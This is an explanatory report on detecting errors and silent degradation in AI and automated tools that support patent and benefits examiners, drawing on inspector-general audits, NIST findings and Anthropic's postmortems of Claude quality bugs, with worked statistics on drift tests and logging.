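# Real-time error monitoring for AI tools that assist examiners

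## What counts as an error, and what it means to catch one in real time

Patent examiners, benefits officers and radiologists decide individual cases, and more and more of them use decision-support tools to do it. A decision-support tool is software that gives a person a search result, label, score or draft, while the person remains responsible for the decision. In this report, an examiner is anyone who uses that output to decide an individual case. Real-time error monitoring means detecting, while the tool is in use, that one of its outputs is wrong or that its outputs in general are getting worse.

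People cannot catch errors in real time by checking the tool's outputs against the correct answers, because those answers come too late. The correct answer, or "ground truth", is the result against which people judge an output. For a disputed benefit claim, it might be the amount a tribunal finally awards. It often arrives long after the output, sometimes stays in dispute and sometimes never arrives. A US patent application takes nearly two and a half years to reach a final decision, according to FedScoop's *USPTO seeking AI-driven image search tool for patent examiners*. Meanwhile, the examiner's screen looks much the same whether the tool is working properly or began making errors that morning.

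### One application, two tools

Before a patent application reaches an examiner at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), somebody has to sort it by subject using the Cooperative Patent Classification, a scheme of codes that runs from broad sections to narrow subgroups. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025) gives the example of A23G 9/086, the code for machines that make ice cream in batches in a rotatable container that holds a cooling medium. One application can carry dozens of codes. Codes for what the applicant claims as the invention also get a label, C* ("C-star"), and the office uses these C* codes to route the application to an examiner and to set how much time that examiner gets.

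USPTO built an AI tool to assign the codes and add the C* labels, but it put only the labelling into use and halted the rollout of the rest. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's earlier audit, *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification*, noted in 2023 that the agency relied on contractors for initial classification. The possible errors are much the same whether a person or an AI tool does the classification.

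Suppose the tool assigns an ice cream maker's C* to a code for household refrigerators. The application goes to an examiner who knows refrigerators. She will almost certainly notice the mismatch, and she can file a formal challenge against the label. Her challenge is an override, meaning an examiner's rejection or correction of the tool's output. Now suppose instead that the applicant claims both the rotating container and a new recipe for the mix, and the tool omits the C* for the recipe. The application goes to an examiner who is right for the container, and nothing on the page looks odd to her.

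The other tool searches for prior art, the earlier patents, articles and other public documents that the examiner needs to decide whether the ice cream maker is new. The USPTO added two AI features to its search software. More Like This Document, from October 2021, returns documents similar to one the examiner has already found. Similarity Search, from September 2022, returns documents similar to text that the examiner selects in the application, such as the abstract. Either feature makes an error when it lists an irrelevant document or omits a relevant one.

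Some invented numbers show how differently those two errors behave. Say the office's collection holds eight documents that bear on the ice cream maker, and the tool returns ten documents, five of them relevant. Search engineers measure the result with two fractions:

- precision = relevant documents returned ÷ all documents returned = 5/10 = 50%
- recall = relevant documents returned ÷ all relevant documents in the collection = 5/8 = 62.5%

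The examiner can work out precision from the screen. She reads ten documents, discards five, and loses some time. She can't work out recall, because nobody knows how many relevant documents the collection holds without searching it again by other means. The three missing documents therefore have no effect on her that afternoon, but a competitor may find one years later and use it to invalidate the patent. A short list of results doesn't prove that the search failed, since a truly new invention also produces a short list.

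In every kind of examining, a tool's false alarms are easier to notice than its omissions. A radiologist can see and dismiss a mark that the software put on healthy tissue, but no mark alerts her to a tumour that the software missed. To count omissions, somebody has to repeat the work independently or place seeded cases (test cases with a known correct answer) among the real ones.

Errors can also pass from one tool to the next. The automated search that USPTO announced as a pilot in October 2025 uses an application's classification, specification, claims and abstract to return up to ten documents, according to Mondaq's *USPTO’s AI-Based Search Tools Send Warning To Patent Applicants*. A wrong classification code could therefore make the search results worse too, and the person reading them would see only a list of plausible documents, with no sign of the error.

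### Scores and drafts

Errors in risk scores are harder to identify because they show only across groups of cases. Suppose a benefits agency's tool gives a claim a 20% risk of overpayment, and the claim turns out to be an overpayment. That alone does not make the score wrong, because about 20 out of every 100 claims with that score should be overpayments. If 35 are, the scores are too low.

Once the agency sets a cutoff, such as investigating every claim above 30%, it can be right or wrong about each claim. But nobody investigates the claims below the cutoff, so overpayments among them are rarely found. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists this selective checking as one reason that correct answers are missing. Another is that people change the outcome by acting on the prediction.

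Another problem is deciding what to count as an error in drafted text. Patent examiners already receive such drafts. In April 2026, USPTO officials said that ordinary examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination work, and described a planned system with editable drafts, source links and confidence indicators, according to Mondaq's *USPTO Plans For AI Implementation*. By 23 September, the office's chief information officer was reporting that one software application had generated more than 100,000 summaries of patent applications for examiners in a few months, according to MeriTalk's *AI is a ‘Supportive Assistant’ for Patent Examiners, Official Says*.

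A summary can contain a statement that the application does not support, or it can leave out a feature that matters. The examiner can check an unsupported statement against the application, but she can find an omission only by reading the application itself, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Error rates also depend on what is counted. If a summary makes 20 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The tool is then 99% accurate per statement but makes at least one error in nearly one summary in five, so an error rate means little until the office decides whether to count statements or summaries.

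### Three deadlines that share a name

People use "real time" for three quite different achievements.

The fastest way to catch an error is with a flag, a warning that a particular output may be wrong. The flag has to reach the examiner within seconds or minutes, before she relies on the output. Two numbers describe how well flags work. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and the system flags 40 of the wrong ones and 95 of the 950 correct ones.

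- sensitivity = wrong outputs flagged ÷ all wrong outputs = 40/50 = 80%
- false-alarm rate = correct outputs flagged ÷ all correct outputs = 95/950 = 10%

Although both figures sound respectable, 95 of the 135 flags the examiner sees (70%) are false alarms. Correct outputs so outnumber wrong ones that even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

A correction before the decision has a looser deadline, since it only has to come before the office issues the decision. The examiner may already have relied on the output, searched in the wrong field and lost a week. If a colleague then runs a second search and finds the missing document, the applicant still gets a sound decision. Such checks also produce useful reviewed cases, meaning cases in which a qualified person has judged the output right or wrong.

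An alarm signals that the tool's overall error rate appears to have changed, not that a particular case is wrong. For a busy office, "real time" means within days. Suppose the share of wrong outputs rises from 4% to 6%. An examiner who handles five cases a week goes from getting a wrong output about once every five weeks to about once every three, and is very unlikely to notice the change. But an office with 1,000 such examiners receives 100 extra wrong outputs a week. The detection delay, which is the time or the number of cases between the start of a fault and the alarm, determines how many accumulate. With a two-week delay, the office receives 200 extra wrong outputs.

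Succeeding at one of these does not mean succeeding at the others. An alarm on day ten does not help an applicant whose file was mishandled on day one unless someone goes back and corrects it. Flags can miss a fault that affects every output, because the same fault may also distort the tool's confidence in those outputs. A check can run on every request within milliseconds and still give no information about whether the answer was right, so fast checking is easily mistaken for fast detection. Naveed and colleagues found that sources on generative AI mostly report real-time monitoring, largely to follow live interactions and block forbidden output.

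### Why the usual dashboards stay green

For decades, software teams have tracked uptime (the share of time that a service responds), response time, the volume of requests and the number that fail. These measures are still necessary, but they don't measure whether a patent code is correct. Naveed and colleagues write in their 2026 review that a system can remain available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse. This is silent degradation, a fall in output quality that produces no crash, error message or other visible sign.

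A classification tool that gave every application the same code would show perfect uptime, and quite possibly a better response time than before. The "error rate" on a dashboard of such measures counts failed requests, so a rate of 0.1% doesn't show how often the tool chose the wrong code. Usage figures don't measure the quality of results either. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that USPTO tracked how many examiners used its search features, but not whether their searches improved.

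### How a sound tool goes bad

A tool can get worse without being modified if the kinds of cases that reach it change, which is called input drift. For example, applications for drone batteries might double in a year when the tool learned from files that contained few of them. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier review of 136 studies by largely the same team, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) call this data drift and name it as a common cause of gradual decay. But if the tool happens to be good at batteries, the same shift lowers its error rate. Statistical tests on the inputs can detect the shift, but not whether it is harmful.

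Rules also change, so the same input can come to have a different correct answer. This is called concept change. For example, when the maintainers of the classification scheme split a subgroup in two, an ice cream maker identical to last year's may belong under a new code. Monitoring the inputs won't reveal the change, because they look the same as before. Concept change seems to be the least monitored kind of change. Only two of the 94 sources in the 2026 review monitored it.

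Errors can also arise in the data pipeline. If a feed of newly published patents stops, for example, the search tool keeps searching the old collection and returns ten documents as usual, none of them recent. Missing values, wrong formats, corrupted records and bugs in the software that prepares the data are also pipeline errors, and the 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues lists all four.

The remaining causes are deliberate changes with unintended results. Staff retrain the model or reword the prompt (the standing instructions to a language model) to fix one complaint, and create another. For example, examiners ask for shorter summaries, and the shorter summaries leave out the narrower claims. A vendor can make a similar change to a model the office rents, and the office may not learn the date. Dates matter in practice because an update or a broken feed starts at a particular hour, and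 a log of changes will often show it, whereas a slow change in the cases can go unnoticed for months amid ordinary seasonal variation.

### What practitioners told NIST

The broadest official account of these difficulties is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March as AI 800-4. It records what people who monitor AI systems find hard. Rao, Keller and colleagues began with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside specialists and 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures total 216, although the text elsewhere gives "over 250". The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions,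 so the quotations come from notes and are near-verbatim.

This method gives a good overview of complaints, but it cannot show how often deployed tools fail or which monitoring technique works, and Rao and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They focus mainly on generative AI, though they consider the ideas relevant to other kinds of AI.

Rao and colleagues separate operational monitoring, which checks whether the service stays up, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system continues to work as intended. A notable difficulty in monitoring functionality is the lack of correct answers to compare outputs against. Rao and colleagues quote a paper by Dolin and colleagues saying that correct labels after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", and workshop attendees complained of the same problem. Attendees also asked whether anyone had established a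 performance baseline, and wanted agreed "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether an error rate of 6% is a rise from 4% or a fall from 9%.

Attendees were also concerned about drift. One asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Another wondered how drift can be measured if staff change the tool after every warning, since each change alters what is being measured. Attendees also mentioned the pace of vendors' releases, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", a question that applies to much of the marketing in this field.

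Rao and colleagues think the people who made the functionality remarks wanted methods more than a list of things to watch. The available methods do not quite match the need. In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, nine sources report trouble with distinguishing and measuring drift, and 18 offer some way of dealing with it. Fifteen sources report the problem of missing correct answers, but eight address it, mainly with stand-in measures whose reliability remains an open question. Attendees at the NIST workshops called this pattern the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where looking is easiest.

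## What has happened where errors were not monitored

Detailed accounts are scarce because organisations that don't look for errors have little to publish about them. Two US inspectors general and the AI company Anthropic have described what went wrong with particular tools. None of these accounts is a clean test of monitoring, because nobody knows how many errors the patent office's tools made, the system at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) was not AI, and Anthropic was reporting on its own product.

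### Patent tools with no measure of success

In March 2024, when USPTO had six AI tools in use, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General began an audit that examined two of them, the classification tool and the search tool. It published the audit in April 2025. By July 2024 USPTO had spent about $78.2 million on the two tools, $6.7 million on classification and $71.5 million on search. The auditors looked for a definition of success, among other things.

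An early business case for the classification tool defined success as "less than X% of the documents require a C* challenge", but nobody ever replaced the X with a number. A C* challenge is an examiner's objection to a label. The auditors noted that even with a number, the measure would have covered only the labels and not the tool's other intended job, assigning the codes. The success measures for the next version included "an overall efficient and cost-effective system", which is too vague for any result to contradict.

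Leaving X unspecified lets managers choose a value that makes the tool pass after they have seen the results. If examiners challenge 6% of applications, for example, the tool fails if X is 3 but passes if X is 10. Challenges are also an imperfect count of errors, since they include only those that examiners notice and report. Only 56% of the examiners who answered the auditors' survey knew that AI applied the C* labels.

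A USPTO official told the auditors that success for the search tool broadly meant releasing it. Staff had dashboards of usage figures but no targets to compare them with. The office had started collecting information on whether the tool made searches more complete and reduced rework, but hadn't finished.

The auditors' survey is the nearest thing to evidence about quality, but it is weak. They sent it to 8,805 examiners in August 2024, and 1,822 (about 21%) replied. Among respondents who had used the search features, 40% were satisfied with More Like This Document and 36% with Similarity Search. The auditors warned that the response rate was too low to generalise from. Satisfaction also doesn't measure accuracy, because an examiner might dislike a feature for being slow, or like one that misses documents she never learns about.

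USPTO also had no risk management plan specific to AI. It relied on its "authority to operate" process, the sign-off that every system needs before it goes into use. That process focuses on cybersecurity and privacy, so a tool could pass even if it made classification errors, such as putting ice cream makers under household refrigerators.

The auditors found that USPTO had no basis for judging whether the tools worked. They did not measure an error rate or test whether the office could detect errors in real time. More Like This Document had been in use for about three years by then, and it may have worked well throughout.

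Fairly simple monitoring would have settled some of this. The office could have fixed X before launch and then counted challenges per thousand applications each week. For search, it could have had a second examiner repeat a sample of searches without the AI features to compare how many relevant documents each method found.

In its March 2025 reply, USPTO accepted all five of the auditors' recommendations, which mainly concerned measurable objectives, earlier user involvement and an AI risk plan. It also called its AI practices "among the most robust in the federal government". In December 2024, its risk council had scored every AI-related risk as low severity. Severity combined likelihood and impact, and it's hard to see what evidence the council had about how likely wrong outputs were. The office also said it had explored comparing its automatic classification with its contractors' work,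 which would at least provide a baseline.

Progress since then is hard to judge. The office's chief AI officer stepped down in May 2025, and MeriTalk reported in late October that USPTO was hiring a replacement, a few weeks after USPTO launched its automated search pilot. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025), published that December, repeated the auditors' criticisms about objectives and risk planning. The Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) says USPTO "is working to ensure" that its AI tools are effective, which leaves open whether USPTO has carried out the five recommendations.

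### Survivors' benefits granted by fixed rules

VA's Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans who died from a condition connected to their military service. Software grants some claims for this benefit with no human involvement. It extracts data from scanned documents such as death certificates and application forms, then applies fixed rules that VBA staff wrote. If a claim satisfies every rule, the software produces the decision, the payment and the letter to the survivor. Otherwise the claim goes to a staff member.

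This is rule-based automation, not AI, according to the description in the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Government Accountability Office's chief scientist, also cites the case under automation and discusses AI separately. The system is not decision support either, because no examiner sees a claim before VBA pays it. But the quality checks that missed its errors would have missed the same errors from an AI tool.

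In April 2020 a VBA analyst reported a defect in the automated decisions, which listed the death certificate as evidence but nothing else the agency had received. The VBA service in charge closed the report the same month without changing anything, because it thought the decision and the letter together listed enough to satisfy the law.

More than four years later, the VA Office of Inspector General sampled 160 automated grants from the year to August 2024. All 160 failed the evidence requirement. In 145 cases the letter also omitted "favourable findings", the facts VA has accepted in the claimant's favour, such as the veteran's qualifying service. These findings bind later decision-makers, so a survivor who never received them in writing might have to argue the same point again. Nine of the 160 cases involved a wrong payment.

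The reviewers then scaled these results up to the roughly 8,100 automated grants made that year and estimated that at least 8,000 decisions or letters had a legal deficiency in how they documented evidence. Their best estimate for wrong payments was 418 cases, but it was based on only nine examples, so they reported the cautious minimum of about 190 cases and $2.7 million, counting both underpayments and overpayments. For most of the 8,100 claims, the available evidence did support the grant.

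One wrongly granted claim shows how a fixed rule can fail. WFDD (2026) described a veteran whom VA had recognised as having service-connected hypertension (high blood pressure). His death certificate gave the cause as pulmonary hypertension, a different condition, but the software granted the claim anyway. A rule may have matched the word "hypertension" and ignored the word before it.

VBA checked the automated decisions against a shorter checklist than the one it used for claims that people had decided. Reviewers checked whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result. They did not check the letters for favourable findings or the decisions for a full list of evidence. VBA explained that the checklists for manual work exist to catch "human variance". Automation doesn't have that variance, but it can still repeat the same error in every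 decision.

The Inspector General's team reviewed 20 more decisions from September and October 2025, about five and a half years after the analyst's report, and found similar errors. Few other people were well placed to notice them. Congress had stated in 2022 the principle that automation of these claims "should not be end-to-end", but VA's Office of General Counsel considered it aspirational. Survivors who had just won their claims had little reason to complain about a missing list of evidence.

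VBA disputes part of the finding. It maintains that the decisions meet all legal requirements and that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings, although its own pension staff had agreed with the reviewers in 2025. The error rate therefore depends partly on how the law is interpreted, and also on the rules in force at the time. The reviewers counted at least 7,900 decisions as deficient because they lacked a long-form explanation, which VA's manual then required. VA removed that requirement in March 2025, the same month the reviewers presented their findings. A chart of this kind of error would have dropped sharply that month without any improvement in the software.

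Monitoring would have exposed the evidence problem almost at once. The fault was in every sampled decision, so one person checking one decision against the ordinary checklist would have found it. Payment errors are harder to find. If 5% of grants involve a wrong payment, a sample of 20 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of containing at least one.

VA now expects generative AI to handle document intake, classification and preliminary decisions on disability claims. Thomas warns that the opacity of such systems could make errors harder to detect. A generative tool might omit a favourable finding from one letter and include it in the next, so a reviewer who read only one letter could easily miss the problem. According to FedScoop, the VA Inspector General also found that VA had given clinical staff generative chat tools without proper oversight, which limited its ability to monitor errors.

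### A fault inside a rented model

An office that rents the language model inside its tool also depends on the vendor's monitoring. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three bugs lowered the quality of some answers from the company's Claude models between August and early September 2025.

From 5 August, the longest-running bug misrouted 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers meant for very long documents. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they distributed traffic, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. A separate mistake on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. New code for choosing each next word then exposed an older bug, which could remove the most likely word from consideration. Engineers had removed a workaround that had hidden this bug since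 December 2024, because they believed they had fixed the cause.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation late in the month and deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the misrouting began. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service waited until as late as 18 September for that fix. Anthropic announced on 12 September in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

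Anthropic's engineers ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. But the evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic also admits relying too heavily on noisy evaluations.

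Noise could hide the routing bug. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model normally answers 90% of the questions on a 1,000-question test correctly, but only 70% of those sent to the wrong server.

- with 0.8% of questions misrouted, the score falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points
- with 16% misrouted, it falls by 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points
- chance alone moves the score by about 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 1.9 points, in either direction

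If the test questions went through the same servers as customers' requests, the test would miss the bug for most of August but probably catch it at its peak. Otherwise, it would show no change. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

The bug also affected people more unevenly than the average suggests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. After that, their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server. In an examining office, one examiner could get poor drafts all afternoon while her neighbour's were fine. Anthropic reported how many requests the bug affected but not how many answers were wrong, so nobody can calculate from its account how much the error rate rose.

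It happened again the following spring, for different reasons. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes between 4 March and 16 April 2026. The company first lowered the tool's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. It then introduced a bug that made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. Finally, it added an instruction to keep answers short, after several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. When engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and they removed the instruction on 20 April.

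Continuously testing the model itself would not have caught any of this, because the faults lay in the software around the model. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same public version as its customers. An examining office's tool also has software around its model, including its prompts and the code that fetches documents, so the office has to test the complete tool in the version its examiners use.

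Both times, users noticed the problem before the company's own tests detected it. Fortune (2026) reported that some of them complained of feeling "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. Many of these users were programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works. An examiner reading a summary of a patent application has no similarly quick way to check it, so an office should not count on its examiners to notice a similar decline.

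### When periodic audits are enough

A manager could read about these cases and still decide that a yearly audit is enough for a low-stakes tool. Continuous monitoring costs money and produces false alarms, and examiners correct many errors themselves. Sometimes the manager would be right, and a rough calculation can help to tell when:

extra wrong outputs before discovery = cases per week × rise in error rate × weeks until discovery

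In the earlier example, the office with 1,000 examiners receives 100 extra wrong outputs a week when the error rate rises from 4% to 6%. With yearly audits, a fault that starts at a random time will run for about 26 weeks on average before the next audit and produce about 2,600 extra wrong outputs. If an examiner can correct each one in five minutes, correcting them all will take about 217 hours, and a monitoring system could easily cost more than that labor. But if one in twenty leads to a wrongly refused benefit, 130 people lose money they were owed.

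This calculation assumes that the audit finds the fault. The VA case partly supports the manager, because the fault was constant and reading 20 decisions each quarter would have found it. But VBA did carry out periodic reviews, and doing them more often with the same checklist would not have helped. The independent review began in October 2024, and the Inspector General published it in April 2026.

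Audits can also find things that no automatic alarm would, such as a success measure with an X in it. But auditors who arrive years later depend on what the office recorded, and USPTO recorded mostly usage. They may also be reviewing old work. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's August 2025 audit of USPTO's patent quality reviews covers reviews from fiscal years 2021 to 2023.

Short faults are the hardest for periodic audits to catch. The bug that put stray characters into Claude's answers lasted nine days. An office that tests its tool on one day each quarter would have about a 10% chance (9 in 91) of testing during a fault of that length. Auditors who read stored outputs from the whole quarter would be more likely to catch it, but by then they could only help to correct past cases.

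Periodic audits are therefore a reasonable choice for a tool whose faults tend to persist and whose errors are easy to correct, as long as the office keeps the tool's outputs for auditors to read. The office also needs evidence that the stakes are low. USPTO rated its AI risks as low severity without an agreed measure of whether its tools worked.

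## Recording each case and checking what goes into the tool

Suppose USPTO grants the ice cream maker's patent, and a year later a competitor finds an old Italian patent that should have prevented it. The office wants to know why it missed the document. The document may not have been in the collection that the tool searched that day. The tool may have ranked it fifteenth and displayed only ten results. Or the tool may have listed it third, and the examiner skipped it or opened it and judged it irrelevant. Each cause needs a different fix, and the office can tell which one occurred only if it kept a record of the search.

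The office has to record each output when the tool produces it, because running the search again later won't reliably show what the tool first returned. By then the collection has grown, staff have reworded the prompt, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model. Language models can also answer the same question differently on the same day.

### What to keep for each case

| What to record | What the office can find out from it later |
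|---|---|
| The exact text, fields or images that reached the tool | Whether a page was missing or unreadable before the tool started |
| The output as the examiner saw it | What was wrong, including anything that other software cut off |
| The tool's confidence, if it gives one | Whether wrong outputs tend to have low confidence |
| The versions of the model, the prompt and the software around them | Which change the errors began with |
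| The documents retrieved, in order, and the date of the search index | Whether the right document was available, and how high it ranked |
| The time of the request | Which other cases went through during the same fault |
| Whether the examiner accepted, edited, overrode or ignored the output | Whether the error could have reached the decision |

The version field lets the office compare prompts, but it is easy to omit because it is the same for thousands of cases in a row. If examiners override 40 outputs per 1,000 under one prompt and 65 per 1,000 under the next, an office that doesn't record the version with each case sees only the average of the two rates. Once the office has found the bad prompt, it can also use the field to list the cases that need correcting.

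For tools that draft text from retrieved documents, the list of documents is just as important. A summary can be wrong because the search found nothing useful or found the wrong thing, or because the model misread a good source. Naveed and colleagues say in their 2026 review that telling these causes apart requires assessing the search and the drafting separately. Locating a fault among connected parts was the challenge their sources reported most often (31 of 94). None of the sources monitored a whole system, from the incoming data to what people did with the output.

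### The limits that privacy sets

A complete record of a benefit claim contains the claimant's income and medical history. A US patent application generally stays confidential until 18 months after filing, so a log of searches on it could reveal the invention early. The record also shows how long each examiner spent on a case and how often they disagreed with the tool. Examiners may stop overriding the tool if managers use the record to rate them, and the office would then lose overrides as a way to detect the tool's errors.

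Sending the records to an outside vendor adds to the risk. Vendors host 24 of the 60 monitoring tools that Naveed and colleagues list, and some sources report that passing production data to such services breaks privacy policies. Ten sources describe privacy and data governance as a challenge. Six offer some help, mainly access controls and audit trails, but keeping personal details out of the logs remains an open problem.

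An office can limit what it copies into the monitoring record. The scan of a death certificate is already in a protected case file, so the record can hold a reference to the scan and a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. The office can also delete the full text after a fixed period and keep only counts, such as weekly claims of each type, which are enough for several of the tests below. But if someone later discovers a kind of error that the counts don't cover, the office can't go back and look for it in the deleted text.

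Records have to last until the correct answer is known. Patent decisions take nearly two and a half years, so a rule that deletes records after one year would erase most of them before anyone could learn whether the search had worked.

### Checks that take milliseconds

Some faults are visible in the input itself, and ordinary software can find them before the tool runs. The software needs a schema, which lists the fields that should be present, the type of each and the values it may take. Naveed and colleagues cite TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source program, as a mature example. It can learn a schema from past data, compute statistics and report anomalies. A person still has to review the learned schema, because the program may accept missing birth dates as normal if a tenth of past claims lacked them.

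Missing fields do the most harm when software fills them with valid values. If a claimant leaves "monthly income" blank and the software converts the blank to zero, the tool returns an ordinary-looking score for a person with no income. The check for missing fields therefore has to run before the conversion. Finding impossible values often requires comparing two fields, for example to catch a date of death that precedes the date of birth.

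For scans, the software can confirm that the file opens, that no page is blank, and that the text reader recovered a plausible number of real words from each page. If the office sets a high minimum for the word count, the software rejects more of the scans that would mislead the tool, but it also rejects handwritten evidence, and the people who sent it wait longer.

A stale index needs a different kind of check because the problem is an outdated collection rather than the examiner's request. USPTO publishes new applications every Thursday, so the newest one in the index should never be much more than a week old. That date can look current even if only part of a feed arrived. A stronger check is to search for text from a few documents published that week and confirm that each document appears at the top of the results.

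To catch version changes that the vendor does not announce, the software can compare the version label on each response with the one the office approved. But a label can stay the same while the service behind it changes, as it did when Anthropic's servers misrouted requests in 2025. The office can therefore also send the same 50 inputs every night and compare the answers. If a change alters 5% of outputs, the chance that at least one of the 50 differs is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Since a language model's wording varies anyway, the comparison works best on parts that should stay fixed, such as the classification code. A difference shows only that something changed, and the new answer may be better.

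An input can be complete, readable and possible, and so pass all of these checks, but still be wrong for the tool. "Pulmonary hypertension" was a valid entry on a valid death certificate. Similarly, if the tool was trained on monthly incomes and a new feed supplies yearly ones, each figure is still possible for some claimant. The error becomes obvious only when somebody looks at many claims together and sees that incomes appear to have risen twelvefold.

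### Comparing this month's cases with last year's

Banks have worked on this problem for a long time. A credit scorecard is a formula that estimates the chance that a borrower will stop paying. If it predicts that 5 of 100 new customers will default within twelve months, the bank must wait twelve months to find out. In the meantime, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, banks test whether today's applicants still resemble the people from whose records the scorecard was built. An input-drift test for an examining office follows the same steps:

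1. Choose a reference window, a past period for which the office knows the tool's error rate.
2. Choose a current window, such as the last 30 days, and move it forward each day.
3. Calculate a distance between the cases in the two windows.
4. Compare the distance with a threshold, and investigate if it is larger.

For cases that fall into groups, the usual distance is the population stability index. Let p be a group's share of cases in the reference window and q its share in the current one:

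index = sum over all groups of (q − p) × ln(q/p)

If a group grows, both factors are positive, and if it shrinks, both are negative, so every change adds to the index. Identical windows give zero. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb: an index below 0.1 means a very slight change, from 0.1 to 0.2 a minor one, and above 0.2 a significant one. Some practitioners put the upper threshold at 0.25. The formula fails when a new type of case arrives, since p is then zero and the office can't divide by it. The usual fix is to replace the zero with a small number, but the size of that number affects the result.

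The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is useful for quantities such as age or page count, because it needs no groups. Suppose 60% of applications in the reference window ran to 40 pages or fewer, and only 45% of current ones do. The gap at 40 pages is 0.15. The statistic is the largest such gap at any length:

D = maximum over x of |share of reference cases at or below x − share of current cases at or below x|

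Both measures depend on how many cases the office has. With ten groups and 100 current cases, the stability index averages about 0.09 (the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of cases) even when nothing has changed, and it exceeds 0.1 about a third of the time. With 10,000 cases, that average falls to about 0.0009. A fixed threshold of 0.1 therefore raises far too many false alarms in a small office and may miss real changes in a large one.

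Statistical significance has the opposite weakness. Suppose a group's share rises from 50% to 50.5% among 100,000 cases. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about twice in 1,000 tries, so a standard test would flag it, yet the index is 0.0001 and no examiner would notice any difference. Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss both problems and describe how to measure how much the index varies by chance. The office simulates thousands of months by drawing cases from the reference mix, calculates the index for each, and sees how high it goes when nothing has changed. It can then set a threshold that chance alone would rarely exceed. Testing many fields every day will still produce false alarms, which the alarm rules have to handle.

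Du Pisanie and colleagues add two cautions that apply well beyond banking. First, if a shift in one attribute lowers applicants' scores and a shift in another raises them, the average score may not change, so the office should test each attribute separately. Second, a drift test can't distinguish a change in the people from a change in the measurement. In their hypothetical example, a new lender checks the credit of everyone in the market. Every customer then has an extra credit enquiry on file and gets a riskier score, although nobody's risk has changed.

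### A small shift that does harm, and a large one that doesn't

Suppose an office handles three types of case, and reviewed cases have shown that its tool gets 2% of the first type wrong, 5% of the second and 20% of the third. In the reference window the three types made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the work. Now they make up 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is

(0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) + 0 + (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 = 0.063

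which is comfortably below 0.1. Du Pisanie and colleagues also suggest measuring how far the two distributions overlap. Adding the smaller of the two shares for each type gives 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2, an overlap of 90%, which sounds just as harmless. But the overall error rate has changed:

- before: 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 6.5%
- after: 0.4 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 8.3%

In an office with 5,000 cases a week, that is 90 more wrong outputs a week, and the drift test raises no alert. The tool is as accurate on each type of case as it was before, but it now receives more of the types it handles badly.

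If the shares instead move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 70%, 6% and 24%, the index rises to 0.46, more than twice the level that counts as significant. But the error rate stays at 6.5% (0.70 × 2% + 0.06 × 5% + 0.24 × 20%).

| Shares of the three types | Stability index | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 (reference) | 0 | 6.5% |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 0.063 | 8.3% |
| 70 / 6 / 24 | 0.46 | 6.5% |

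The index goes wrong in both directions because its formula contains no error rates. An office that knows the error rate for each type can put the new shares into the error-rate sum, which would have shown the 1.8-point rise as soon as the mix changed. This works only while the tool's error rate within each type stays the same, and only if the office has sorted its cases into types that differ in difficulty. If it had merged the second and third types, it would have seen the merged group grow from 50% to 60%, but not that all the growth was in the hard cases.

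### Text and images

Monitoring systems use embeddings to track inputs such as patent specifications and X-rays, which cannot be sorted into a few simple types without someone reading them first. An embedding model turns each document or image into a long list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. Each list is a point in space, and the office can measure how far this month's points have moved from the reference points.

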